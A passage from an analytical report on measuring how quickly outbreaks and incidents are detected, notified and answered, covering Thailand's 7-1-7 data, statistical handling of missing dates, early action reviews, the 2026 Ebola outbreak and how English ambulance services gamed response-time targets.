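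It is harder to establish whether faster reports reduce harm. In the best-known study of breach laws, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that US state laws requiring companies to tell affected people about breaches had cut the resulting identity theft by about 6%. That supports disclosure to people who can protect themselves, but the study did not test whether reporting to an authority within 24 hours reduces harm more than reporting within 72.

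### Short reports in stages

NIS2 and DORA deal with the conflict between speed and accuracy by requiring several reports. According to the recitals in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, the NIS2 early warning should contain only the information needed to make the authority aware of the incident and to let the organisation ask for help. Where applicable, it also indicates whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. The organisation can leave causes and costs for the final report.

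Early reporting is easiest to justify when one attacker is using the same method against many targets. A two-line warning on the first day might help the next victim, if the authority passes it on, whereas a complete account a month later would come too late. The early report also creates a dated record of what the organisation knew, which is harder to revise later than an account written after the investigation.

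Each reporting stage, however, takes time from people who are trying to stop an intrusion, and a small organisation may have only one or two who understand what is happening. Under the NIS2 recitals, governments should ensure that reporting does not divert resources from handling the incident, but this does not solve a shortage of staff. Early assessments are also often wrong. This problem is greatest under India's six-hour limit, because an organisation may know little by then beyond the fact that something has happened. An authority that receives many thousands of such reports may also struggle to find the few that need attention.

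The short first stage seems worthwhile only if the authority acts on the early warning within hours. If it merely files the warning, it would lose little by waiting for the 72-hour notification, and responders would gain two days of uninterrupted work. NIS2's 24-hour limit for the authority's reply is therefore as important as the organisation's reporting deadline, and authorities could report how often they meet that limit. A slower first report is easier to defend for public filings, because investors trade on them and an early mistake can be expensive.

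Better forms would make early reporting easier. In June 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft common template for GDPR breach reports. According to Mondaq's *Data Breach Notification* (2026), the template replaces free text with a fixed list of 25 incident types and includes an option for cases in which an organisation cannot yet tell whether anyone took the data. This option lets organisations report on time without guessing, and lets authorities count how many first reports lacked this information. The consultation closed on 5 August, after which the Board still had to finalise the template and set a date for national authorities to adopt it.

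## Collecting dates and computing results

A bank reporting a cyber incident under DORA has to supply its own timestamps. Most organisations that measure timeliness have no such rule, so somebody has to find the dates afterwards in registers, emails and laboratory records. The largest effort of this kind so far was in Thailand, where Watakulsin and colleagues applied 7-1-7 to 1,435 public health events from January 2024 to June 2025. They report both the results and how staff found the dates.

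### How Thailand dated its events

Thailand's 13 health regions already used a surveillance database to report every event that met national criteria. About two-thirds of the events in the study were single cases. A government working group built a second database for 7-1-7. A regional health officer types in an event's ID, and the database fills in details of the disease. The officer then reads the surveillance entry, early field reports, the investigation report and the laboratory results, and enters the milestone dates by hand.

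The database limits the values an officer can enter, which catches some typing errors. Eight consultants trained in field epidemiology also check the data. They normally review a random quarter of events because they do this in addition to their usual jobs, but they checked every event for the study.

Most regions began this work only in January 2025 and went back through the events of 2024, so they reconstructed many of the dates afterwards. In interviews, staff complained that no single record contained all the dates. District teams often carried out the response, but regional staff had to record when it happened, so the regional staff phoned the provinces and sometimes got no answer. They also entered much of the same information in both databases. One staff member said that data sometimes disappeared when they went back to edit an entry. Another did not know whether "detection" meant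 the day a patient fell ill or the day the patient reached hospital.

Much of this trouble arises because the person entering a date is not the person who did the work. The staff's own suggestions would help. They wanted date fields on the investigation form, a link between the two databases and a role for districts in entering data. A ministry starting from nothing could assign the dates like this:

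| Milestone | Search first | Search next | Who enters the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Case investigation form | Interview with patient or family | Lead investigator |
| Detection | Clinic register or surveillance entry | Laboratory request form | Whoever recorded the event |
| Notification | System timestamp or call log | Email to the health authority | Officer who received the report |
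| Each response action | Dispatch order, laboratory result or vaccination record | Situation report | Leader of that action |

Software should flag out-of-order dates but not reject them, because detection can come before emergence under the endemic rule, and treatment can start before anyone notifies the authorities. A second person should also use the original documents to date a random sample of events without seeing the first person's entries, because a checker who sees the existing date first is likely to accept it.

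If an interval misses its target every time, its definition may be faulty. In Thailand, the detection date for extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis was the day a patient tested positive for ordinary tuberculosis. Notification had to wait for a culture to show the resistance, which takes 3 to 12 weeks, so nobody could have met the one-day limit. Watakulsin and colleagues suggest starting the notification interval at the culture result.

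A blank field can mean that an action does not apply, that it has not happened yet, that it happened on an unknown date, or that nobody knows whether it happened. The database needs a separate code for each. It should also accept a date range when the exact date is unknown. For example, a response that ended between the third and sixth day after notification met the seven-day limit.

Impouma and colleagues started with WHO's database of African outbreaks and searched for missing dates in a second WHO system, national bulletins, emailed situation reports and journal articles. After this search, 22% of the outbreaks still lacked a date needed to time notification, and more lacked one needed to time detection. They excluded an outbreak only from the intervals for which it lacked dates. They also compared the outbreaks they kept with the full set, by disease, region and national income, to check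 whether the sample was representative.

### What the denominator does

The Thai results look like this:

| Interval | Events with usable dates | Median (middle half of events) | Met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1,299 (91%) | 0 days (0–5) | 1,109 (85%) |
| Notification | 1,241 (86%) | 0 days (0–2) | 903 (73%) |
| Early response | 860 (60%) | 2 days (0–5) | 718 (83%) |
| All three | 827 (58%) | | 410 (50%) |

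The combined rate of 50% is close to the 52% (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83) expected if lateness in each interval were independent of lateness in the others.

The median of 0 days for detection looks too low, since few patients appear in a register on the day they fall ill. For many events, the count of days probably began only when the event met the criteria for reporting. The median was 5 days for the dangerous and emerging diseases, few of which are endemic in Thailand.

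The 50% is 410 of the 827 events with complete dates. The share for all events would also be 50% if those with missing dates did as well as the others, and 29% (410 of 1,435) if they all failed. Neither is likely, but the two cases suggest how to put bounds on the answer.

At least 25 of the 608 events with incomplete dates failed the target, so the overall pass rate must be below 71% (1,018 of 1,435), the rate if all 608 had met it. Among respiratory infections, 118 events missed the notification limit, but only 102 of the events with complete dates failed any part of the target. At least 16 of the late notifications must therefore belong to events with incomplete dates. The same subtraction for the other disease groups gives at least 9 more failures.

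```
complete events that failed = 827 − 410 = 417
lower bound = 410 / 1,435 = 29%
upper bound = (1,435 − 417 − 25) / 1,435 = 69%
```

The real number of known failures is probably well above 25. Of the incomplete events, 414 had a usable notification interval. If 27% of these were late, as in the whole data set, about 113 failed on notification alone, and the upper bound would be 63%. Thailand's health ministry could count the failures exactly from the individual records.

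The share of missing dates also varied by disease. Response dates were available for 91% of events involving dangerous and emerging diseases but only half of those involving vaccine-preventable diseases. The dangerous and emerging group also had the best response times, so fast responses are overrepresented among events with complete dates. Weighting each disease group by its share of all 1,435 events gives a combined pass rate of 48%. This eases the concern about the mix of diseases, but the pass rate could still be too high if staff were more likely to lose track of slow responses within each group.

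Some figures in the paper's abstract differ from those in its tables. According to the abstract, no hotel event met the full target, but the table shows that one of seven did. Either figure is weak evidence about hotels, because only seven of the 39 hotel events had complete dates. The abstract also reports that 95% of dangerous disease events were notified on time. The table gives 90% (189 of 211), and the 95% seems to be the share of dangerous disease events that had usable notification dates. The tables are the better source because they include the counts behind each percentage.

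### Means, medians and small improvements

Delays cannot be shorter than zero but can last for months, so a few very long ones pull the mean far above the typical value. In the talk *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022), who runs a public database of software failures, describes a log update at the company Wistia that counted as a 116-hour incident but did not worry the staff much. If a company had one such incident in a quarter and 19 others that lasted an hour each, the mean would be 6.75 hours and the median would be 1 hour.

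Another advantage of the median is that analysts can calculate it before every event has finished, while a mean requires every value. They can rank an unfinished event among the longest without knowing its final length, and the median stays the same as long as more than half of the events have finished.

A median alone hides slow events. Thai hotels had a median detection time of 0 days, but a quarter of their events took 26 days or more to detect. Watakulsin and colleagues attribute the poor hotel results mostly to Legionnaires' disease, which doctors often test for only after ruling out more common infections. Results should therefore include a high percentile, such as the 90th, as well as the median.

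Managers often want to know whether a new tool or procedure has made the response faster. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report Google published in 2021, Davidovič used simulation to test whether MTTR could be used to detect such an improvement. His data came from three companies with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to slides on the site of USENIX, a computing association. He repeatedly split the incidents into two groups at random, shortened those in one group by 10% and compared the two means.

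*Measuring Incident Duration*, an independent analysis of the same question, summarises his results. MTTR did not reliably fall when he shortened incidents, and it sometimes fell when he had changed nothing. The median and the 95th percentile did not work well either. Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the runs, MTTR was longer in the group with the shortened incidents.

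Incident durations vary so widely that chance can hide a 10% improvement in the mean. *Measuring Incident Duration* uses a distribution in which the median incident lasts 70 minutes and one in 20 lasts more than nine hours, which gives a mean of about 153 minutes. With 100 incidents in each group, the difference between the two groups' means typically varies by about 26% through chance alone.

The analysis also estimates how many incidents are needed to detect an improvement. It compares the geometric means of the durations, calculated by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back. It counts a success when the improvement is statistically significant.

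| True reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

The geometric mean suits software incidents but not 7-1-7 data, because it is calculated from logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, and at least half of the Thai detection times are zero.

Nash concludes that organisations should stop using MTTR and study their incidents in depth. She also found almost no relationship between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was. *Measuring Incident Duration* agrees with her about the mean but considers durations useful for detecting large changes and for comparing many organisations at once. This position is more convincing because the simulations show only that small samples cannot reveal small changes. If a country's detection times vary as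 much as the durations of these incidents, 40 outbreaks a year might be enough to detect a halving of the typical time, but not a 10% fall.

### Events that are late to enter the data

Ending a study while some outbreaks are still going can make recent outbreaks look shorter than they were. Impouma and colleagues ended their study of African outbreaks on 31 December 2019, when 29 had not yet ended. An outbreak that began in October 2019 could therefore have an end date only if it lasted less than three months. This may explain some of the fall in the median time from start to end, from 131 days for outbreaks that began in 2017 to 45 days for those that began in 2019.

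The researchers also used a statistical model that can include unfinished outbreaks by treating their duration so far as a minimum. In that model, outbreaks from 2019 ended at 0.94 times the rate of those from 2017 (95% confidence interval 0.63–1.43), so there was no sign of improvement between the two years. The model also adjusts for disease, region and several other factors, which may account for part of the difference, but much of the apparent fall probably came from the cut-off date.

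Right truncation is harder to notice than an unfinished outbreak because slow events are missing from the data until someone detects them. Suppose ten outbreaks begin on the first of every month, and health workers detect five of them after 5 days and five after 40 days. An analyst who extracts the data on 31 December finds all ten of November's outbreaks but only the five fast ones from December. The pass rate for detection appears to rise from 50% to 100%, although detection has not become faster.

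The simplest correction is to leave out recent events. If detection almost never takes more than 40 days, the analyst can exclude any outbreak that began less than 40 days before the data were extracted. To keep the recent events, the analyst can estimate how many are missing:

```
a    = days between emergence and data extraction
F(a) = share of all delays that are no longer than a days

estimated number of events = events recorded so far / F(a)
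```

December's outbreaks began 30 days before extraction, and in earlier months half of all delays were 30 days or shorter. The estimated total is therefore 5 / 0.5 = 10 outbreaks, of which 5 met the limit, so the corrected pass rate is 50%. This assumes that detection was as fast in December as before, which may be what the analyst wants to test. The estimate is also unreliable for very recent events, because F(a) is small and one extra report changes the result a lot.

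A fuller method estimates the distribution of delays from all the data at once. An event that began a days before extraction can appear in the data only if its delay was a days or shorter. The probability of its recorded delay of d days is therefore f(d) / F(a), where f(d) is the probability of a delay of exactly d days and F(a) is the probability of a delay of a days or shorter. The analyst looks for the distribution that makes the full set of recorded delays most probable.

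### Dates without times

Most health records give a date but no time, which matters much more for a 1-day limit than for a 7-day limit. If a nurse records an outbreak at 23:00 on Monday and reports it at 01:00 on Tuesday, the delay is 2 hours. If another nurse records one at 01:00 on Monday and reports it at 23:00 on Tuesday, the delay is 46 hours. Both delays appear in the data as 1 day and meet the 1-day limit. When the recorded delay is k days (k ≥ 1), the actual delay is more than k − 1 days and less than k + 1 days.

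If events are equally likely to happen at any hour, about half of the delays recorded as 1 day lasted longer than 24 hours. A model can allow for this by treating each date as a 24-hour range, but recording the time of notification is better, and phones and surveillance systems usually store it anyway. Results in whole days cannot show, for example, whether Thai health workers met their 3-hour limit for dangerous diseases.

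### Events that nobody detects

Timeliness data exclude outbreaks that die out before anyone notices them. Better surveillance detects some of these outbreaks, often long after they start, which can make the results look worse.

Suppose a district has 20 outbreaks every year. In the first year, staff detect 10 of them, 8 within a week, so the pass rate for detection is 80%. The district then trains its clinics, and the next year staff detect 18, 11 of them within a week. The pass rate falls to 61%, although the share of all outbreaks detected within a week has risen from 40% to 55%.

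Correcting the recorded delays cannot fix this, because the missing events have no dates. A second, independent source can be used to estimate roughly how many there are. Suppose clinics record 30 outbreaks in a year, laboratories record 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Clinics then found 12 of the laboratories' 20 outbreaks, or 60%. If clinics also found 60% of all outbreaks, the total was about 50. The two lists contain 38 different outbreaks, so both missed about 12. The true number missed is probably higher, because both lists are likely to include large outbreaks and miss small ones.

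### Ten events, worked through

The following outbreaks are invented. The "Intervals" column gives the days for detection, notification and early response, in that order.

| Event | Emergence | Detection | Notification | Response complete | Intervals | Full target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Jan | 5 Jan | 5 Jan | 10 Jan | 2, 0, 5 | Met |
| 2 | 8 Jan | 12 Jan | 13 Jan | 19 Jan | 4, 1, 6 | Met |
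| 3 | 11 Jan | 12 Jan | 15 Jan | 20 Jan | 1, 3, 5 | Missed |
| 4 | 14 Jan | 4 Feb | 4 Feb | 9 Feb | 21, 0, 5 | Missed |
| 5 | 20 Jan | 23 Jan | 24 Jan | 27 Jan | 3, 1, 3 | Met |
| 6 | 25 Jan | 6 Feb | 7 Feb | Unknown | 12, 1, ? | Missed |
| 7 | 2 Feb | 2 Feb | 2 Feb | 16 Feb | 0, 0, 14 | Missed |
| 8 | 9 Feb | 15 Feb | 16 Feb | 22 Feb | 6, 1, 6 | Met |
| 9 | 13 Feb | 18 Feb | 18 Feb | Unknown | 5, 0, ? | Unknown |
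| 10 | 15 Feb | 27 Mar | 29 Mar | 7 Apr | 40, 2, 9 | Missed |

In order, the detection times are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 12, 21 and 40 days. With ten values, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth, or 4.5 days. The 90th percentile is the shortest time within which at least 90% of the events were detected. Here it is the ninth value, 21 days, though some software interpolates between values and gives a different answer. The mean is 9.4 days, longer than seven of the ten detection times.

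A confidence interval shows how far a pass rate could differ from the system's long-run performance because of chance. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For x events that met the limit out of n:

```
centre     = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)
half-width = z × √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 ) / (n + z²)

z = 1.96 for a 95% interval
```

For detection, x = 7 and n = 10. The centre is 8.92 / 13.84 = 0.64 and the half-width is 0.25, so the interval runs from about 40% to 89%.

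| | Detection | Notification | Early response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with dates | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Median | 4.5 days | 1 day | 5.5 days |
| 90th percentile | 21 days | 2 days | 14 days |
| Met the limit | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 40–89% | 49–94% | 41–93% |

Whatever the two missing response dates turn out to be, the median response time will be between 5 and 6 days.

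Four of the eight events with complete dates (50%) met the full target. Event 6 is missing a date but is a known failure because it failed on detection. The result for all ten events is best reported as a range, from 4 of 10 to 5 of 10, depending on whether event 9 passed. Adding only event 6 to the complete events would give 4 of 9, but this method makes the rate too low on average, because an event with a missing date can be a known failure but never a known pass. The confidence interval for 4 of 10 starts at 17% and the one for 5 of 10 ends at 76%, so ten events give very little information about how often this system meets the target.

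More events narrow the confidence interval but don't reduce the uncertainty from missing dates. In the five-country study, 11 of 41 events passed, which gives an interval of 16% to 42%. In Thailand, 410 of 827 passed, which gives 46% to 53%, far narrower than the 29% to 69% range that is possible once missing dates are considered. Comparing years also requires many events. If a country's true pass rate rises from 50% to 60%, it needs nearly 400 events in each year to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

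## Reviewing events to find the cause of delay

A close look at one outbreak may be enough to show a ministry what to fix, although it can take hundreds of events to show that a pass rate has changed. An outbreak of pertussis (whooping cough) in Vanuatu took 26 days to detect, 1 day to notify and 24 days to respond to, so reporting does not seem to have been the problem. The figures don't show whether parents waited before taking children to a clinic or nurses mistook the cough for a cold. Those problems need different remedies, so somebody has to ask the people who were there what happened.

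### How an early action review works

WHO's procedure for finding the cause of delay is the early action review. WHO's *Emergency Response Reviews* describes it as a quick method for events of any size, based on the 7-1-7 intervals. WHO recommends holding the review in the first or second week of an outbreak.

Uganda used the method on 8 and 9 July 2026 to review its outbreak of Bundibugyo virus. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* describes the steps:

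1. The health ministry brought together 74 people, of whom 38 were its own staff and 36 came from partner organisations.
2. They split into nine groups by area of work, such as surveillance, laboratories or logistics, each with a trained facilitator and a note-taker.
3. Each group reconstructed the dates for its own area and compared the intervals with the 7-1-7 limits.
4. It listed bottlenecks, which are conditions that delayed action, and enablers, which are conditions that sped it up.
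5. It proposed an immediate remedy for each bottleneck and, in some cases, a longer-term one.
6. On the second day, all the groups met to check one another's findings and discuss whether each remedy was feasible and who would own it.

One bottleneck was a border post that did no routine screening after 6 pm. The surveillance group proposed prefabricated screening units at all official crossings, followed by permanent buildings and staff. Paying the staff depends on budget decisions outside the health ministry's control.

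The Ugandan review is weakest on who must carry out each remedy and by when. The published table assigns remedies to groups, not named officials. Most deadlines are "immediate and continuous" and none is a calendar date, so it would be hard to tell whether a remedy was late. The surveillance group received five of the 17 immediate actions, and the reviewers doubted that it could carry them all out at once. A more useful entry for the border post would name one official, a date and the evidence required, such as a week of night-time screening logs.

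Uganda also held its review in the eighth week. The organisers chose to wait because a two-day workshop would have taken responders away from their work while cases were rising. This was reasonable, but the findings came too late to change the early response. A one-hour meeting in the second week, just to agree on the dates and which delay was longest, might have been a better compromise.

### What reviewers found in five countries

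The five-country study by Bochner and colleagues gives the fullest account of what such reviews tend to find. Officials chose 41 events from 2018 to 2022 that had usable records and represented the threats their countries faced. They took dates and causes of delay from existing reports, then checked them in a one-day workshop in each country.

| Type of event | Events | Met detection (median) | Met notification | Met response (median) | Met all three |
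|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 7 (6 days) | 9 | 9 (3 days) | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable | 10 | 3 (16 days) | 6 | 1 (31 days) | 0 |
| Respiratory | 6 | 4 (4 days) | 6 | 4 (4 days) | 3 |
| Food- or water-borne | 5 | 4 (1 day) | 3 | 0 (17 days) | 0 |
| Spread by insects and other carriers | 5 | 1 (38 days) | 3 | 4 (4 days) | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 3 (2 days) | 2 | 2 (7 days) | 1 |
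| All | 41 | 22 (54%) | 29 (71%) | 20 (49%) | 11 (27%) |

Some responses may have been slower than the table shows, because when the date of a response action was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had.

If success in one interval had no bearing on the others, about 19% of events (0.54 × 0.71 × 0.49), or 8 of the 41, would have met the full target. Eleven did, so successes cluster. The mix of diseases explains about a third of the difference, since performance was good in every interval for haemorrhagic fevers and bad in every interval for vaccine-preventable diseases. The rest could be because some places are good at everything, but with 41 events it could also be chance. Thailand's results showed no clustering, so a ministry shouldn't assume that fixing detection will speed up its response too.

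The researchers sorted 129 bottlenecks by cause and by the level of the health system where they arose. The intermediate level covers districts, provinces and similar authorities.

| Interval | Bottlenecks | Clinic or community | Intermediate | National | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 41 | 25 (61%) | 9 (22%) | 3 (7%) | Health workers did not suspect the disease (12) |
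| Notification | 32 | 9 (28%) | 14 (44%) | 7 (22%) | Whoever found the event did not report it (7) |
| Response | 56 | 12 (21%) | 22 (39%) | 19 (34%) | Money or other resources were not available quickly (9) |

The remaining bottlenecks arose at several levels or at an unknown one. Many of the 162 enablers were the opposites of bottlenecks. For example, the most common enabler of detection was a health worker suspecting the disease. For response, 45% of enablers were at the national level, often because central government supplied money or staff that a district lacked. This suggests that ministries could help by training clinic staff to recognise diseases and keeping emergency funds ready for districts.

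These counts show how often people mentioned each cause, which may differ from how much delay it produced. Suppose ten outbreaks each lose a day to poor phone coverage and one loses 60 days waiting for a vaccine. Phone coverage would get ten mentions and the vaccine one, although waiting for the vaccine caused six times as much delay. Reviewers could avoid this problem by estimating the days lost to each bottleneck. The people who identified the causes had also often run the response, and may have found it easier to blame a fuel shortage than their own decisions.

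### Routine reviews in Uganda and Liberia

Uganda went on to review 42 events while they were still under way, between October 2021 and December 2022. According to results cited in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026), 52% of these events met the detection limit, 74% met the notification limit, 45% met the response limit and 24% met all three.

The findings are supposed to feed into each country's National Action Plan for Health Security, which sets priorities and helps attract funding. Bochner and colleagues report that the five pilot countries put priority actions into their operational plans, but not how many of those actions were completed. In Uganda, the reviewers of the 2026 outbreak noted that several of its bottlenecks, including patchy monitoring of deaths and poor sharing of data across borders, had already come up in earlier Ugandan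 reviews.

Liberia has the more complete data. From January 2024, its surveillance officers entered the dates of each event in a spreadsheet. They could also record up to three bottlenecks per interval, which they classified using a standard list of 36 categories. Jetoh and colleagues analysed 134 events up to June 2025. Of these, 97 (72%) met the time limit for detection, 131 (98%) for notification, 79 (59%) for response and 58 (43%) for all three. The analysis excluded another four events, mainly because laboratory testing had been severely delayed. Excluding events for being slow is bad practice, though counting all four as failures would lower the full pass rate only to 42%.

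Mpox accounted for 82 of the events. Half of these met the full target, compared with a third of the other events, perhaps because mpox skin lesions are easy to see.

Officers recorded 542 bottlenecks, 319 of them in the response. Two-thirds of the response bottlenecks were shortages of money or problems with logistics, such as broken motorbikes and a lack of fuel. Officers recorded about 2.2 bottlenecks for each interval that missed its limit and 1.1 for each that met it. Intervals that met their limits still accounted for 331 of the 542 bottlenecks because there were 307 of them and only 95 late ones. Bottlenecks seem to be associated with delay, although officers may also have looked harder for causes after missing a target.

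The enablers are much less informative about why some events were faster than others, because officers listed at least one for nearly every event in every interval. They credited well-trained health workers in almost half of all entries.

Liberia's list includes the category "delayed approvals", but nobody used it. Perhaps officials always approved action quickly, or perhaps officers waiting for someone to release money recorded a shortage of money instead. Recording the dates when each request was received and decided would distinguish slow approvals from a shortage of money.

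### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

The outbreak that Uganda reviewed had started in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where it grew faster than any previous Ebola outbreak. By 6 October, the DRC had 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). An early report by WHO (2026) gives these dates for the DRC:

- 24 April: a health worker, the first case then known, fell ill. (Another passage in the report puts this on 25 April.)
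- 5 May: WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province. Four health workers had died there within four days.
- 13 May: a rapid response team carried out an in-depth investigation.
- 15 May: the national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Bundibugyo virus and the government declared an outbreak.

If the alert was the first record of the event, detection took 11 days. Laboratory confirmation, one of the seven early response actions, came 10 days after the alert, so the response also missed its seven-day limit. The notification interval is unclear because WHO's report does not show when the local health authority first heard of the event. DW's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* reports that residents had raised concerns about suspicious deaths by the end of April. If someone recorded those concerns, detection may have been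 on time and notification several days late.

By the time of the announcement, the outbreak had 246 suspected cases. Think Global Health (2026) calculated that this was five times the size of the West African epidemic when it was announced in 2014. Such a large outbreak was unlikely to be only three weeks old, and investigators soon estimated an earlier start. On 20 May, Reuters (2026) reported that WHO thought it had probably begun two months earlier. In August, WHO used genetic sequencing to date the start to February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026).

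| Evidence for the start | Start | Days until the alert of 5 May |
|---|---|---|
| First case known in mid-May | 24 April | 11 |
| Deaths described in a Red Cross report, never confirmed as Ebola | 30 March | 36 |
| WHO's estimate of 20 May | About 20 March | About 46 |
| Genetic sequencing | February | 66 to 93 |

In an early report, WHO attributed the delay to health workers not suspecting Ebola, in an area where other viruses cause similar symptoms. It described a "four-week detection gap" between the first illness and confirmation, though the dates in the report are about three weeks apart. The African Union's public health agency, Africa CDC, also attributed the delay to low suspicion.

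Slowness to suspect Ebola can't be the whole explanation. A laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, had tested 20 samples with a standard test for the more common type of Ebola, and all were negative. Somebody therefore suspected Ebola, and training staff to suspect it sooner would not have stopped the negative results from misleading them. The remedy for that part of the delay is a test that covers rarer species, or a rule that samples go to Kinshasa when patients keep dying after a negative result. WHO's report does not date the local tests, so we can't tell how much of the delay each cause accounts for.

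Uganda met all three limits, taking 6 days to detect its imported cases, less than a day to notify and 2 days to respond. Its advantages included treatment beds and trained staff from earlier outbreaks, and an informal warning about suspected cases in Ituri. Officials appointed an incident commander within three hours of laboratory confirmation.

The detection and notification results are uncertain because they depend on which date counts as detection. The first confirmed patient had sought care in western Uganda before a private hospital in Kampala admitted him on 11 May, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Staff took a sample that day. The official detection date is 14 May, when a community leader alerted a senior health official. If the hospital's sample counts as the first record of the event, detection took 3 days and notification took another 3, which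 misses the one-day limit for notification. Whether it should count depends on whether the staff suspected Ebola when they took it, which is unclear from the published accounts. The Ugandan reviewers did list low suspicion and late referral in private facilities as bottlenecks, a weakness not apparent from the official result that all three targets were met.

The DRC's changing start date also affects when to hold a review. If it is held in the second week, people remember events clearly and can still correct the response, but may know very little about the outbreak's first months. Reviewers should treat early conclusions about detection as provisional and reopen them if investigators find earlier cases.

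### Whether reviews speed up the next response

The evidence that reviews make health systems faster is weak. Resolve to Save Lives' before-and-after account of Ebola in Uganda is inconclusive, because the country had been building its laboratories and response teams for nearly two decades and would probably have improved somewhat without reviews.

After a review, a country may also do better just by chance, because countries are most likely to review their worst outbreaks. In the five-country study, three-quarters of events were detected within 19 days. A country that took 19 days to detect one outbreak, reviewed it and changed nothing would therefore have about a 75% chance of detecting the next one at least as quickly.

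Specific remedies are easier to assess. In Nigeria, the median time to respond fell from 6 days to 2 after the government set up a fund for early investigations, according to a study that Bochner and colleagues cite. This is still a before-and-after comparison, but having money available could clearly help a team set out sooner.

In Liberia, 41% of events met the full target in the first half of 2024, 36% in the second half and 50% in the first half of 2025. These differences were not statistically significant, and 50 of the 60 events in the last period were mpox. Jetoh and colleagues estimate that they would need another two or three years of data to reliably detect a change of one or two days.

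A ministry could get a clearer answer about whether reviews shorten delays by choosing at random which districts begin reviews first and comparing their later delays with those of the others. All districts, including those still waiting for reviews, would have to record their dates from the start.

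## How response-time targets are gamed

Every calculation so far depends on people recording dates honestly. When jobs, money or reputations depend on a time limit, some people game it, which means they meet it by changing the record, the definition or the order of their work, without making the improvement it was meant to bring about. The two best-documented cases come from England, where governments set an eight-minute limit for ambulances and a four-hour limit for hospital emergency departments. Researchers found evidence of both gaming and real improvement in each case.

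### The eight-minute ambulance target

Ambulance services in England had until March 2001 to start reaching 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening ("category A" calls) within 8 minutes. From 2002 to 2005, the government gave each service a public rating of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on this target. A service that reached fewer than 65% of its category A calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive might lose their job.

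Recorded performance improved quickly. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 in 2004–05. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without a public ranking, and their services reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. When the Welsh service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%.

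Response times did not improve for less serious calls, which counted for less in the star ratings. The ratings included no 8-minute limit for these calls, and only one service a year reached 75% of them that quickly. A looser limit of 14 or 19 minutes did apply but carried less weight, and the number of services that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04. Rising demand may explain some of this, but services seem to have shifted effort to the calls that counted more toward their ratings.

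### Altered times, late clocks and reclassified calls

The Commission for Health Improvement, then England's health service inspectorate, found that staff at one ambulance service had "corrected" response times of more than 8 minutes to less than 8. It then examined the distribution of response times in every service. Normally the number of calls falls fairly smoothly as response times get longer. In about a third of services, the number of calls spiked just under 8 minutes and dropped sharply just after.

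Even an ambulance crew that hurries can't control its arrival to within a few seconds, so a sharp drop in recorded responses at exactly 8 minutes is good evidence that somebody changed the records. Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003) reports that the alterations improved recorded performance by 2% to 6%. The Commission blamed loose guidelines, poor understanding of the software and fear of failure, among other things. Bevan and Hamblin compare the 6% with improvements of up to 20% since 1999 and conclude that most of the progress was real.

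That conclusion covers only altered times. Bevan and Hamblin were more worried about what counted as a category A call and when the clock started. Under the rules of the time, the clock started once the call handler had established the call's details, which left room for interpretation. A service that started its clock a minute late would record an 8:40 response as 7:40, and the distribution of response times would show no suspicious jump.

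In 2006 government auditors found that six of the 31 services had misreported their times. Some had set their systems to start the clock only after a detailed diagnosis, or had failed to synchronise the clocks on their servers. Others had changed a call's category afterwards to suit the response time they had achieved (Public Finance, *Trusts misreported response times*, 2006).

Downgrading late calls can substantially raise a service's pass rate. Suppose a service receives 100 category A calls and reaches 70 in time. If it downgrades 10 of the 30 late calls to category B, its pass rate rises from 70% to 78% (70 of 90). Staff at many services told the Commission that late calls were downgraded, but the Commission found hard evidence at only one service. The share of emergency calls put in category A varied fivefold between services, far more than differences between their patients could plausibly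 explain. Some of that variation may have been honest disagreement, since each service decided for itself what counted as life-threatening.

Exposure did not always stop services from altering recorded times. The Commission had named Wiltshire's service among the worst offenders. Auditors later found that its control room staff had manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, even though the leadership had changed at least twice. At least three of the six services in the 2006 audit had also altered times in 2002–03. The government then required approval for changes to the relevant computer systems and got software suppliers to stop services from making such changes themselves.

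Staffordshire's record shows why a single type of check is not enough. MCRU (2002), a research unit at the University of Sheffield, analysed the service's reported times and found signs that staff had recorded a small proportion as shorter than they were, but concluded that the service still reached at least 75% of emergencies within 8 minutes. But in 2006 the auditors listed Staffordshire among the services whose data problems were mainly reclassified calls, which an analysis of response times alone could easily miss.

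Services could also meet the limit without falsifying anything. The clock stopped when the first approved responder arrived, even if the patient needed an ambulance to get to hospital. According to a presentation by Turner (2017), the old system led services to send a car just to stop the clock, dispatch vehicles before anyone knew what was wrong, and send several to the same patient. Staff then called off the extra vehicles. In 2015–16, the share of dispatches called off ranged from 4% to 46% across services (National Audit Office, 2017).

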